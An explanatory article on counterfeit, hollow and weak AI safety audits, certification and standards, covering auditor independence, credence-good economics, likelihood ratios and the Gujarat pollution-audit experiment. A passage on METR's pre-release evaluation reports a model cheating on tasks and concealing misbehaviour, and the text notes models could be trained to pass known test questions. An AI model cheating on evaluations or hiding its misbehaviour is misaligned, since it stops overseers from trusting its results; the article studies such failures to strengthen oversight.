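# Counterfeit and hollow AI safety audits, certifications and standards

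## What AI safety audits, certificates and standards are meant to do

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system for reading scans needs to know whether the system is safe, and so does a regulator who decides what hospitals may buy. Usually neither can find out by testing it, so they depend on assurance, which is any statement an examiner makes so that other people can rely on a claim about a system or a company. Safety audits, certificates and the standards behind them are the main tools of assurance for AI. Whoever acts on the statement (a customer, regulator, insurer or the public) is the relying party. Assurance can look sound even when the examiner did no real examination or examined the wrong thing. It can also be accurate but have no effect.

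Relying parties struggle to judge the safety of AI systems themselves because they lack access and expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the details that bear on the safety of the most capable systems are confidential, often for good reasons, and take an expert to interpret. More openness by companies would help, but somebody would still have to examine the private material and report on it. Even people with money at stake can lack the expertise. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and the paper is not a neutral source, because it comes from the Digital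 Trust Council and argues for certification.

### Evaluation, standard, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Some evaluations measure skill in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. An evaluation does not determine whether a system complies with a rule. For example, whether a high score on a hacking test is acceptable depends on a rule that is not part of the test.

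A standard is a published set of requirements against which someone examines a system or company. *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out the general vocabulary for this work. It comes from ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write standards for most industries. It defines a requirement very broadly, as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. "The developer shall consider the risk of misuse" would qualify, and so would a numerical limit on how often a model may comply with dangerous requests.

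An audit is an independent examination against stated criteria, made so that others can hold someone to account. The ISO/IEC definition requires only gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand, so an audit could satisfy it even if nobody read the report. AI researchers tend to ask for more. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that makes accountability the purpose of the audit, and treats the performance test as one stage in a longer process in which the audited organisation must answer for the result.

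Audits vary considerably in depth, so a relying party learns little from knowing only that one took place. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the top level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and judge levels three and four technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

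Certification is a third party's formal attestation that a system, process, person or company meets the stated requirements. When a company makes the same statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is a higher body's recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. Buyers could easily miss the ISO/IEC vocabulary's warning that an attestation does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

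### First, second and third parties

Who carries out an examination matters as much as what they do. In a first-party examination, the organisation that provides the product examines it. In a second-party examination, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. ISO/IEC also counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. A third-party examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Independence means being free in practice from the provider's control or authority. If a company brings in an outside consultant but controls the consultant's work, the examination is still first-party, even if the report carries the consultant's name.

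This allows for an examiner whom the company selects and pays but does not formally control. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) quotes a stricter definition, in which third-party auditors have "no obligation or contractual relationship to the audit target". Many commercial certifiers would not meet that definition, since their clients hire them under contract. A claim of "third-party certification" can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

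### The chain from standard to consequence

Assurance is a chain in which someone writes a standard, an examiner applies it, an accreditor vouches for the examiner, a relying party acts on the result, and someone imposes a consequence if the claim was false. Most of these links are visible in an example from American courts. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's profile. The software produces a likelihood ratio, a number that compares how well the evidence fits two hypotheses about whose DNA it is. The makers of one such program, STRmix, reported in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases. Jin and colleagues chose to study it because its audits resemble those of AI in hiring and health care.

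In 2020, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard that sets requirements for validating the software. Without a common standard, each laboratory would choose its own tests, and a judge could not tell a demanding study from an easy one. A loosely worded standard causes some of the same problems. Jin and colleagues read five published audit reports and found that all five could pass as compliant with such a standard while falling short of its goals.

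The next step is the examination. Before using the software in casework, a laboratory runs it on test samples to work out an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample (how many people's DNA, how much of it) for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. Because the laboratory uses another firm's product, this is a second-party examination of the software in ISO/IEC's terms. But it is a first-party examination of the laboratory's own methods, which are also before the court. A certifier can issue a seal without examining anything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) reports that TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold privacy certification to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often made no checks at all.

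Accreditation exists because people who rely on an examiner's work, such as a judge relying on a forensic laboratory or a website's visitors relying on TRUSTe, cannot watch it being done. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reported wide shortcomings in American forensic science and recommended accrediting laboratories and writing standards for them. Frontier AI has no such system yet, so careless auditors can use the same title as careful ones. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for a programme to accredit auditors and for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

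According to ISO/IEC, an accreditor's authority may come from government, from contracts or simply from acceptance in the market. Adding another examiner to vouch for the accreditor would leave open who vouches for that examiner. At some point the chain has to end in a person or body that can impose consequences for false statements.

The relying party has to use the audit's result. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* the courts excluded the software's output because the samples lay outside the laboratories' operational ranges, a limit the audit had set. In *U.S. v. Anderson* the court counted compliance with published standards, including ASB's, in favour of admitting the evidence. That is a reasonable use of a standard, but compliance supports the evidence only as far as the standard is sound. A relying party who checks that a certificate exists but not what it covers gets very little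 from the work behind it.

The last step is acting on the result. The body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it, though that may mean admitting its own mistake. Drawing on management research, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues argue in *AI Certification* (2021) that certification changes what companies do only if failing an assessment badly damages the applicant's reputation or market power. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and dangerous capabilities, made a similar point in an early statement of purpose, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, which said that auditors' recommendations need the backing of regulatory authority. Without consequences, a company can ignore a bad report, and an auditor who issues a false report can still keep the fee.

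Some evidence suggests that certification works as intended. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified firms were more likely to have the required practices and that firms with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations, which may arise because cleaner firms are more willing to apply. Aviation has a fuller chain of safety checks than most industries. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe its independent external auditors, traceable procedures under a recognised standard, whole-system tests for faults that arise at that level, and oversight by public authorities. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after an update to the control software went into service without adequate review. Davis and colleagues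 regard such accidents as rare in aviation and note that AI mostly lacks the same protections.

### Why safety is a credence good

A buyer can judge some goods, such as clothes, before purchase and others, such as wine, after using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, the credence good, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk. The part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows about cars may be able to tell whether it needed replacing.

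Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. In one, buyers do not know what they need but can tell afterwards whether the problem has gone. In the other, they know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food or dolphin-safe tuna. AI safety is mostly the second kind. Buyers know they want a thoroughly tested system, but a year without an accident could be the result of thorough testing or luck. Cihon and colleagues call the extreme cases "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect without inside information. One of their examples is how extensively a system was tested before release.

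*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) models a seller who can provide high quality at cost *c_h* or low quality at a lower cost *c_l*, and who charges a price *p_h* for high quality. An honest seller earns *p_h* − *c_h*, while one who delivers low quality and charges for high earns *p_h* − *c_l*, so the gain from cheating is *c_h* − *c_l*. Applied to AI, this means that the more real safety work costs, the more a seller gains by imitating it.

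Buyers lower what they will pay to allow for imitations, which can drive careful sellers out of the market. Suppose that buyers value a careful product at *v* and an imitation at nothing, and believe that a share *s* of sellers are careful. They will then pay at most *s* × *v*, the average value of a purchase. If that is below a careful seller's cost, *c_h*, careful sellers lose money on every sale and leave, which lowers *s* further. This is the "market for lemons" that George Akerlof described in his 1970 analysis of used cars, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply it to AI. They add that voluntary disclosure may not solve the careful firm's problem. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that publishes little avoids this.

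Dulleck and colleagues tested four things that might keep sellers honest, namely liability, verifiability, reputation and competition among sellers. They used a laboratory market with 936 participants and switched each one on and off in every combination. Under liability, sellers had to supply a quality good enough for the buyer's need. Under verifiability, buyers could see what they had received, so sellers could not charge for something else. Theory predicted that either of these would be enough for an efficient market. In the experiment, liability had a crucial effect and verifiability a minor one at best. Reputation did little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied less than buyers needed.

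For AI, this favours liability, the last link of the chain, over more disclosure. But the experimenters enforced liability perfectly, so that sellers under that rule could not supply too little, and no court or regulator manages that. Their buyers also learned afterwards whether the good had met their need, whereas harm from an AI system may take years to appear, or may never be traced to the skipped work.

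An audit is itself a credence good. A thorough report and a hasty one can look the same to the reader, and an auditor who skips the work saves *c_h* − *c_l*, just as a developer does. Certification therefore moves the problem of trust from the product to the auditor. This can still be an improvement if someone monitors the auditors, since a few auditors are easier to monitor than many products.

### The main forms in 2026

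Outside assessments of frontier models are the form closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. A developer gives an outside organisation access to a model, often shortly before release, and one or both publish some of the results. Most are evaluations rather than audits. Evaluators told NPR that there are no common standards for how they work with companies or what their reports must include.

Management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, set requirements for how an organisation is run. A certifier checks whether a company has the required policies, responsibilities and review procedures and follows them. The certificate is therefore only indirect evidence about any particular model.

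Security attestations such as SOC 2 are common among firms that sell software to other firms. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company's security controls, the measures that protect its systems and its customers' data. A company can have excellent security controls and still sell a model that gives dangerous advice.

The law still rarely requires AI audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. The EU's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators, NPR reports. Six large technology companies made a voluntary promise in a September 2026 White House document to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

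## Counterfeit, hollow and merely weak assurance

The outside examinations that six technology companies promised in September 2026 may be sound, or they may be counterfeit, hollow or merely weak.

### The three definitions

Assurance is counterfeit when the examination did not take place as the report or certificate states. TRUSTe's privacy seals were counterfeit whenever the company claimed to have verified a website's policy but had not looked at it. If a report lists 200 tests but the examiner ran only 20 and made up the other 180, the report is counterfeit as to those 180, however well the examiner ran the 20.

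Assurance is hollow when the examiner did what the report describes, but the process could not have exposed the danger that people take it to rule out, or had no effect on that danger. Every sentence in a hollow report may be true, so it is harder to criticize than a forgery.

Weak assurance comes from a limited examination whose limits the examiner states. Suppose an evaluator has a model for three days, tests only its hacking ability, and reports exactly that. Readers learn only a little about the model, but they know how limited the evidence is. The best current audits of frontier models reach only the first of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, but they are weak rather than hollow as long as the auditors say what they could not check.

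Hollow assurance can result from a failure of independence, scope or consequence. Independence fails when the examined company controls who examines it, what they see or what they publish. For example, a company that may edit the auditor's report can remove the most important finding. Scope fails when the auditor examines the wrong thing, such as an older version of the model, or the company's written policies when the danger lies in the model's behaviour. Consequence fails when the auditor reports a danger but the company releases the system unchanged because nobody with the power to stop the release acts.

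*Beware safety-washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by February 2023, gives an early list of ways for a company to look safer than it is, and the list fits this division fairly well. One way is to choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient, which is a failure of scope. Another is to set up a safety team and feature it in the media but give it little power, which is a failure of consequence. The distinction matters because different failures need different repairs. Paying auditors from a neutral fund doesn't fix a useless test, and improving the test doesn't help if the company is allowed to delete the result.

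### Would the verdict have differed?

To tell sound assurance from the counterfeit and hollow kinds, a relying party can ask whether the verdict would have been different if the system had been unsafe. If the auditor would have passed it either way, the pass carries no information about safety. The likelihood ratio, the same kind of number that DNA software produces for a court, expresses this exactly:

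likelihood ratio = P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

The numerator is the probability that the auditor passes a safe system, and the denominator is the probability that the auditor passes an unsafe one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is safe after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a buyer starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a system is safe. A good auditor passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so after a pass the odds are 4.75 to 1 and the probability of safety is 4.75 / 5.75, or about 83%. A hollow audit might pass 99% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones. Its ratio is about 1.04, and a pass raises the probability of safety only to about 51%. The buyer's starting belief matters as well:

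| Belief in safety before the audit | After a pass in the good audit | After a pass in the hollow audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 51% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% |

The first row shows why passing a good audit does not prove that a system is safe. A buyer who had strong reasons for suspicion should still think, even after the pass, that the system is more likely unsafe than safe.

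A fail in the hollow audit is much more informative than a pass. The auditor fails 5% of unsafe systems and 1% of safe ones, so a buyer who starts at even odds should be about 83% confident that a failed system is unsafe. A problem reported by a lax auditor therefore deserves attention, even though this auditor catches only one unsafe system in twenty, compared with sixteen in twenty for the good auditor.

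A strict audit is not necessarily useful. If an auditor passes only 5% of applicants, whether or not they are safe, the pass rate for safe systems divided by the rate for unsafe ones is exactly 1, so a pass is no evidence of safety. A high overall pass rate doesn't prove that an audit is hollow either, since most of the applicants may be safe. The buyer needs to know how the pass rates for safe and unsafe systems differ, but the rate for unsafe systems is hard to measure because doing so requires systems already known to be unsafe.

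Each ratio also applies to only one danger. A SOC 2 examination, for instance, may have a high ratio for lax security and a ratio near 1 for dangerous advice. A counterfeit certificate has a ratio of 1 for every danger if the seller would have issued it whether or not the danger was present. Weak assurance has a modest ratio for the narrow danger the examiner tested, and the report doesn't cover the others.

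A sound audit can lose its value after the auditor has finished. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several instances of a language model to pursue plans with many steps. People had assumed that models that only produced text could not act in this way, which was true until someone built the program. According to the paper, no internal audit that considered only current uses had foreseen or tested for the risk. An audit from 2022 could therefore have been sound for the system as people then used it and close to worthless a few months later, even though nobody had changed the model or the report.

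The ratio does not measure whether an audit affects what the company does. An auditor may tell safe systems from unsafe ones almost perfectly and still have no influence on which ones the company releases. The relying party should also ask whether anyone would have delayed, changed or withdrawn the system after a bad verdict. If nobody would have, even an accurate audit did nothing to reduce the danger.

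### Three hard cases

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot a thousand times, in plain words, to help build a weapon. It refuses every time, and the auditor sincerely reports that it is safe. Suppose also that almost any chatbot refuses such a plain request, including chatbots that would help if the request were slightly disguised. The audit is hollow through a failure of scope, because an unsafe model would have passed as easily as a safe one. The auditor's honesty doesn't change how likely either model is to pass.

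In the next case, a certifier sells a certificate without examining anything, and the system happens to be safe. The certificate is still counterfeit, because the definition concerns the examination, not the system. The system's buyer is right about its safety only by luck, and would have believed the same of a dangerous system with a certificate from the same certifier. A buyer who discovers the fraud should return to their earlier confidence in the system's safety, or perhaps somewhat lower, because companies with something to hide have more reason to buy a sham certificate. The buyer should not conclude from the fraud that the system is unsafe.

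The hardest case to classify is an honest report that somebody else overstates. An evaluator tests a model for hacking skill, finds little, and says clearly that the tests covered nothing else. The company then advertises the model as "independently audited for safety". Calling the evaluator's work hollow would be unfair, but the definition of hollow assurance depends on which danger people think it rules out, and the advertisement has led them to think the audit rules out more than it does.

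Whether a report is weak or hollow assurance depends on the claim someone uses it to support. The report is weak assurance that the model has little hacking skill and hollow assurance that the model is safe in general. The company that made the hollow claim is responsible for it, but the evaluator may share some responsibility if it had the right to correct the company in public and stayed silent.

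### Washing, decoupling and ritual

The company in this last case is audit washing, which means using an inadequate audit to claim credit for safety or legality that the audit does not show. Audit washing is a misuse of assurance, whereas hollowness is a fault in the assurance itself. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned that AI auditing could turn into audit washing unless the requirements became more specific and the auditors more independent. They attributed much of the risk to the vagueness of the word "audit", which leads people to expect something like a financial audit. They called this expectation "fanciful at this stage".

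Safety washing is broader, because a company can do it without any audit. *Beware safety-washing* defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is not so. The term is modeled on greenwashing, and the post's example is a hotel bathroom notice that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. The hotel saves on laundry, and guests may come to think of towels as an important environmental problem, even if everything on the notice is true.

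*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the term for current tests' systematic overestimation of language models' safety. This later definition does not require anyone to deceive. The paper presents the term as new, though the forum post had used it at least three years earlier. It distinguishes "structural decoupling" between test results and behaviour from ordinary distribution shift, in which a model does worse because the inputs in use differ from those in the test. It also describes five mechanisms of safety washing and combines them into a Safety Washing Index, a rubric with several criteria for auditing evaluations. Safety washing in this sense is close to hollowness through failure of scope. The index would have to meet the same standard as any other audit, by giving worse scores to evaluations that miss dangerous models than to evaluations that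 catch them.

Ethics washing covers claims about ethics in general. *Beware safety-washing* cites a *Forbes* article, which describes it as lip service or window dressing about the principles of AI ethics. The *Forbes* article also calls picking whichever guidelines are easiest to adopt "ethics shopping". An auditor could honestly confirm that a company follows guidelines chosen this way, but the choice would already have determined the result.

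Sociologists described a related pattern decades earlier, called decoupling, in which an organisation's formal structure is separated from what it does in practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt departments, programmes and procedures because others regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and an organisation that enforced them closely would create a public record of its inconsistencies. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure and let people do the work in other ways.

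Meyer and Rowan listed some signs of this. Goals become vague, performance data disappear from view, inspection becomes ceremonial, and categories replace results, so that hospitals count patients treated rather than patients cured. An AI company that published the number of safety reviews it had completed, but not how often its models helped with dangerous requests, would fit the description. Meyer and Rowan expected this pattern where outputs are hard to judge, as they are with credence goods, and named schools, government agencies and research and development units as examples.

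Decoupling can exist in a company that has never been audited. It produces hollow assurance when an auditor infers the company's practice from its formal structure. A certifier who reads the policy on releasing models, but never checks whether actual releases followed it, will pass both a decoupled company and a well-run one.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as audits spread from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and many other areas. It argued that there was a tension between what people expected of audits and what audits could do. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) acknowledges weaknesses that critics found in this argument. The argument relied heavily on Britain, tended to "sample on the dependent variable" (choose cases because they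 already showed the effect in question), and lacked an account of the mechanism by which these effects last and change. The book is therefore better evidence that auditing can become a ritual than of how often this happens.

### Whether hollowness needs intent

Assurance can be hollow without anyone intending it. The auditor with the useless weapon question meant well, and everyone else involved may have too. An investigator who looked only for outright liars would miss three of the four groups that the *Forbes* article on ethics washing describes: the ignorant, people whose good motives slipped, and people who stretch the truth.

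Meyer and Rowan also argued that decoupled organisations depend on good faith. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and inspecting them closely would question that assumption. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and governments often accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable than inspecting and controlling it. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since people who have committed themselves in public often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They offered these ideas as propositions for others to test. The propositions show how hollow assurance could persist without anyone deceiving others, but they don't establish how common that is.

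Their point about outsiders complicates the idea that the relying party has been tricked. A purchasing officer may need a certificate for the file and not want to know more. The company, the certifier and the buyer could then all be content with a hollow certificate, while the people at risk from the system would have had no say.

Counterfeiting usually involves intent, because somebody has to state that an examination took place when it did not, but the definition does not require it. A clerk who mistakenly attaches one client's test results to another client's certificate has produced counterfeit assurance without lying. The right response depends heavily on intent. Punishment may deter a certifier who sells false reports, but it will not help a sincere auditor who needs a better method.

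### Whether a poor audit is better than none

Those who favour starting with imperfect audits can argue that people learn to audit AI systems only by doing it, and that early audits also get companies used to keeping records and granting access and help regulators find out which questions to ask. Several works partly support this view. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a note for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argue that an industry of professional AI auditors under government oversight could bring accountability without discouraging innovation. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, concluded that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and "may be value-enhancing". Even *Beware safety-washing* concedes that some of what it criticises might be better than nothing.

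None of this shows that poor audits become good ones. Farley and Lansang discuss mandatory audits against established standards, which are very different from a quick voluntary test. Meyer and Rowan accepted that ceremonial structures might make organisations more effective in the long run, but explicitly took no position on whether their overall effect was good.

The opposing view is that false assurance is worse than none. *Beware safety-washing* gives two of the main reasons. People who wrongly feel secure take fewer precautions, and a company that can get a reputation for safety cheaply has less reason to pay for actual safety. These are the author's opinions, and the post has no data on AI. It does quote a report on food labels, in which a marketing firm found that welfare and "natural" claims on animal products made more than half of consumers more inclined to buy. This is some evidence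 that labels affect choices even when buyers cannot check them, although the survey covered eggs and meat and measured intentions rather than purchases.

Manheim and colleagues also think that bad auditing can do harm, but for somewhat different reasons. They warn that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", but their main complaint is that a growing number of inconsistent and quickly outdated standards splits up effort and makes it harder for any good method to become the common one. They say that industry-led efforts lack credibility and undermine others. The preprint of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful". The abstract of the published version is milder, saying that current approaches "can be actively harmful". To improve audits rather than abandon them, they propose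 an independent board that keeps audit standards up to date, as similar bodies do in aviation and accounting.

A hollow audit can leave a hospital worse off than no audit if the hospital mistakes it for a good one. Suppose a hospital gains 1 unit from adopting a safe system and loses 3 units from adopting an unsafe one. It should adopt only if it thinks the system is at least 75% likely to be safe. If safe and unsafe systems are equally likely and there is no audit, it declines, and so neither gains nor loses. If it instead receives the hollow audit from the earlier example and mistakes it for the good one, it believes that a system that passes is 83% likely to be safe and adopts it, when the true figure is 51%. Out of every 1,000 systems that come up for audit, it adopts 495 safe ones and 475 unsafe ones, for an average loss of about 0.93 units per system.

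If the hospital loses only half a unit on each unsafe system, it would have adopted every system without an audit, for an average gain of 0.25 units. The hollow audit stops one unsafe system in twenty, which raises the average gain to about 0.26 before the auditor's fee. The same audit therefore does great harm to a buyer who would otherwise have waited, but slightly helps one who would have adopted the systems anyway. If the hospital in the first version had known how little the audit was worth, it would have declined the systems and lost nothing.

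Those who say that false assurance is worse than none would therefore have to show that those who rely on poor audits overrate them and act differently as a result, or that poor audits crowd out better ones. The second could happen if, for instance, a company with a cheap certificate refuses a thorough examination. Finding audits that missed a danger is not enough, since the buyers might have taken the same risk without them.

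Anyone who defends poor audits as a first step would have to show that later audits improve because of the poor ones, and not because of a scandal or a new law. The improvement would also have to come soon enough to outweigh the harm done in the meantime. This defense is much stronger for weak audits than for hollow ones, because an auditor who states the limits of an examination gains the same practice as one who conceals them, and readers who notice those limits have no reason to be overconfident.

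Examples chosen after the fact cannot settle whether starting with poor audits is better than starting with none. Aviation and accounting have relatively mature audits today, so anyone who picks them as models has selected cases in which early efforts succeeded. Someone who picks famous audit scandals has selected failures, a fault critics found in Power's book. A fair test would compare industries or countries that began with poor audits with similar ones that began with none, measuring the harm along the way and how long each took to develop audits that could catch an unsafe product.

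## Independence and who controls the auditor

If a company can drop its auditor, refuse access or rewrite the report, the auditor has a reason to reach the conclusions the company wants. Frontier AI companies hold many of these powers. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders usually see a developer's private material only under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that the developer has much influence over the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment.

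### Five questions about control

A company can give up one kind of control over its examiner and keep the others, so it helps to ask separately who selects the examiner, who pays, who grants access, who approves the published text, and who can later hire or dismiss the people involved.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and made a similar division. They counted how auditors are selected, paid and rotated as part of independence, and treated access and disclosure as separate features of an audit system.

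When a company chooses which audit results to publish, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety, even if every auditor is honest. The good auditor from the earlier example passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Suppose a company quietly hires four such auditors, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes a report only if at least one of them passes the system. An unsafe system will get at least one pass 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and a safe one almost always will. A buyer who starts at even odds and knows about this practice should be about 63% confident that the system is safe after seeing a pass, compared with 83% if the company had hired only one auditor.

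Payment can influence an auditor's verdict even when the fee is the same whatever the verdict. An auditor on a flat fee may still want next year's contract, as a credit-rating agency wants more business from the firms whose debt it rates. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would stop getting business after an unfavourable report. Owning shares creates a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some assessors come from AI companies and may still hold shares in them, which they often cannot sell for some time.

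Whoever grants access decides which version of a model the evaluator sees and for how long, and which records and staff the evaluator can consult. The evaluator may also need to keep its work private from the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders cannot fully trust evaluators' independence or results if the evaluators lack privacy. A company that could watch an evaluator's test questions might train its model to handle those questions without improving how it handles similar ones.

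A company with the right to approve an audit's text can use it to make changes as small as correcting a date or as serious as deleting a finding. Raji and colleagues cite an audit by the consultancy ORCAA for HireVue, which sells hiring software, as evidence that a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it controls publication.

Examiners may hope to work one day for the company they are auditing, and employees who help them may fear being fired. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which turned out to be central to the company's product plans.

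Good answers to four of the questions do not make up for a bad answer to the fifth. Even if a court appoints the auditor and the state pays them, they will learn nothing about a model that the company won't let anyone see.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if nothing has swayed their judgement. They are independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that anything had.

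In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR published the results with a note on independence, in which it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. It also described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review.

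If that is right, METR was independent in fact. It was not independent in appearance, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

The post's content supports METR's account. METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. A communications team trying to protect OpenAI's image would probably have objected to both statements. But METR also concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which was good news for the company. Readers also cannot tell from one frank report whether other evaluators have quietly left something out.

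Relying parties can seldom tell whether an auditor is independent in fact, because they would need to know what the auditor thought and discussed privately with the company. They can read the contract between the two if someone publishes it, so the appearance of independence matters even when everyone involved is honest.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how dependence affects auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where many polluting factories had to have private auditors measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what would happen if factories lost that control. They randomly assigned factories to the existing system or a changed one, so that any later difference between the groups could be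 attributed to the change.

Under the changed system, the experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random, instead of letting factories choose, and paid them from a central fund. They also arranged back-checks, in which a second team repeated the measurements at some factories, so an auditor who had invented a reading risked being caught.

Under the existing system, auditors reported a suspiciously large number of readings just below the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 100 units. Honest readings from many factories should spread fairly smoothly, with roughly as many between 100 and 105 as between 95 and 100. If many reported readings are just below 100 and hardly any are just above it, either the factories control their emissions very precisely or the auditors are falsifying readings so that factories pass. In Gujarat, true emissions were typically higher than the reported ones,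 which indicates that the cause was mostly false reporting by auditors.

Auditors in the changed system reported more truthfully and falsely declared far fewer factories to be within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, probably because managers expected accurate reports to have consequences.

The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it does not cleanly separate their effects. There is reason to think the back-checks were needed. An auditor the factory cannot dismiss has less reason to please it, but can still save time and money by skipping the work.

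### What carries over to AI

A frontier AI company that chooses its assessor, and can decide not to invite it back, has the kind of power over it that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors, so the assessor faces a similar temptation. The experiment also shows that changing auditors' incentives can change their reports, even if the auditors are no more virtuous than before.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI testing. A second team can sample the same chimney and compare its reading with the first, but AI test results depend heavily on choices that honest testers make differently. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. OpenAI's *A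 shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, allowing a model ten times as much text to work with improved its performance by up to 59%. If a back-check disagreed with the original result, someone would have to rule out such differences before suspecting the original tester.

Random assignment suits a state with many factories and many auditors. It would be harder to use in frontier AI, which has a handful of companies and few assessors with the skill to examine them. METR, one of these assessors, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in late 2026, according to CNBC. Looking for readings that cluster just below a limit would also be harder, because it requires a clear limit and many results, and AI companies' danger thresholds are often judgements about several tests at once.

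Gujarat's factories had no right to refuse an audit, but most outside assessment of frontier models is voluntary, so a company that disliked its assigned assessor could decline to take part. The drop in pollution is therefore the result least likely to carry over to AI, unless someone with power over the companies reads the reports.

### Testing models before release

OpenAI has published more than most companies about the terms on which it lets outsiders test unreleased models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work an assessor produced by using them. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so an assessor could not freely tell readers what it had signed.

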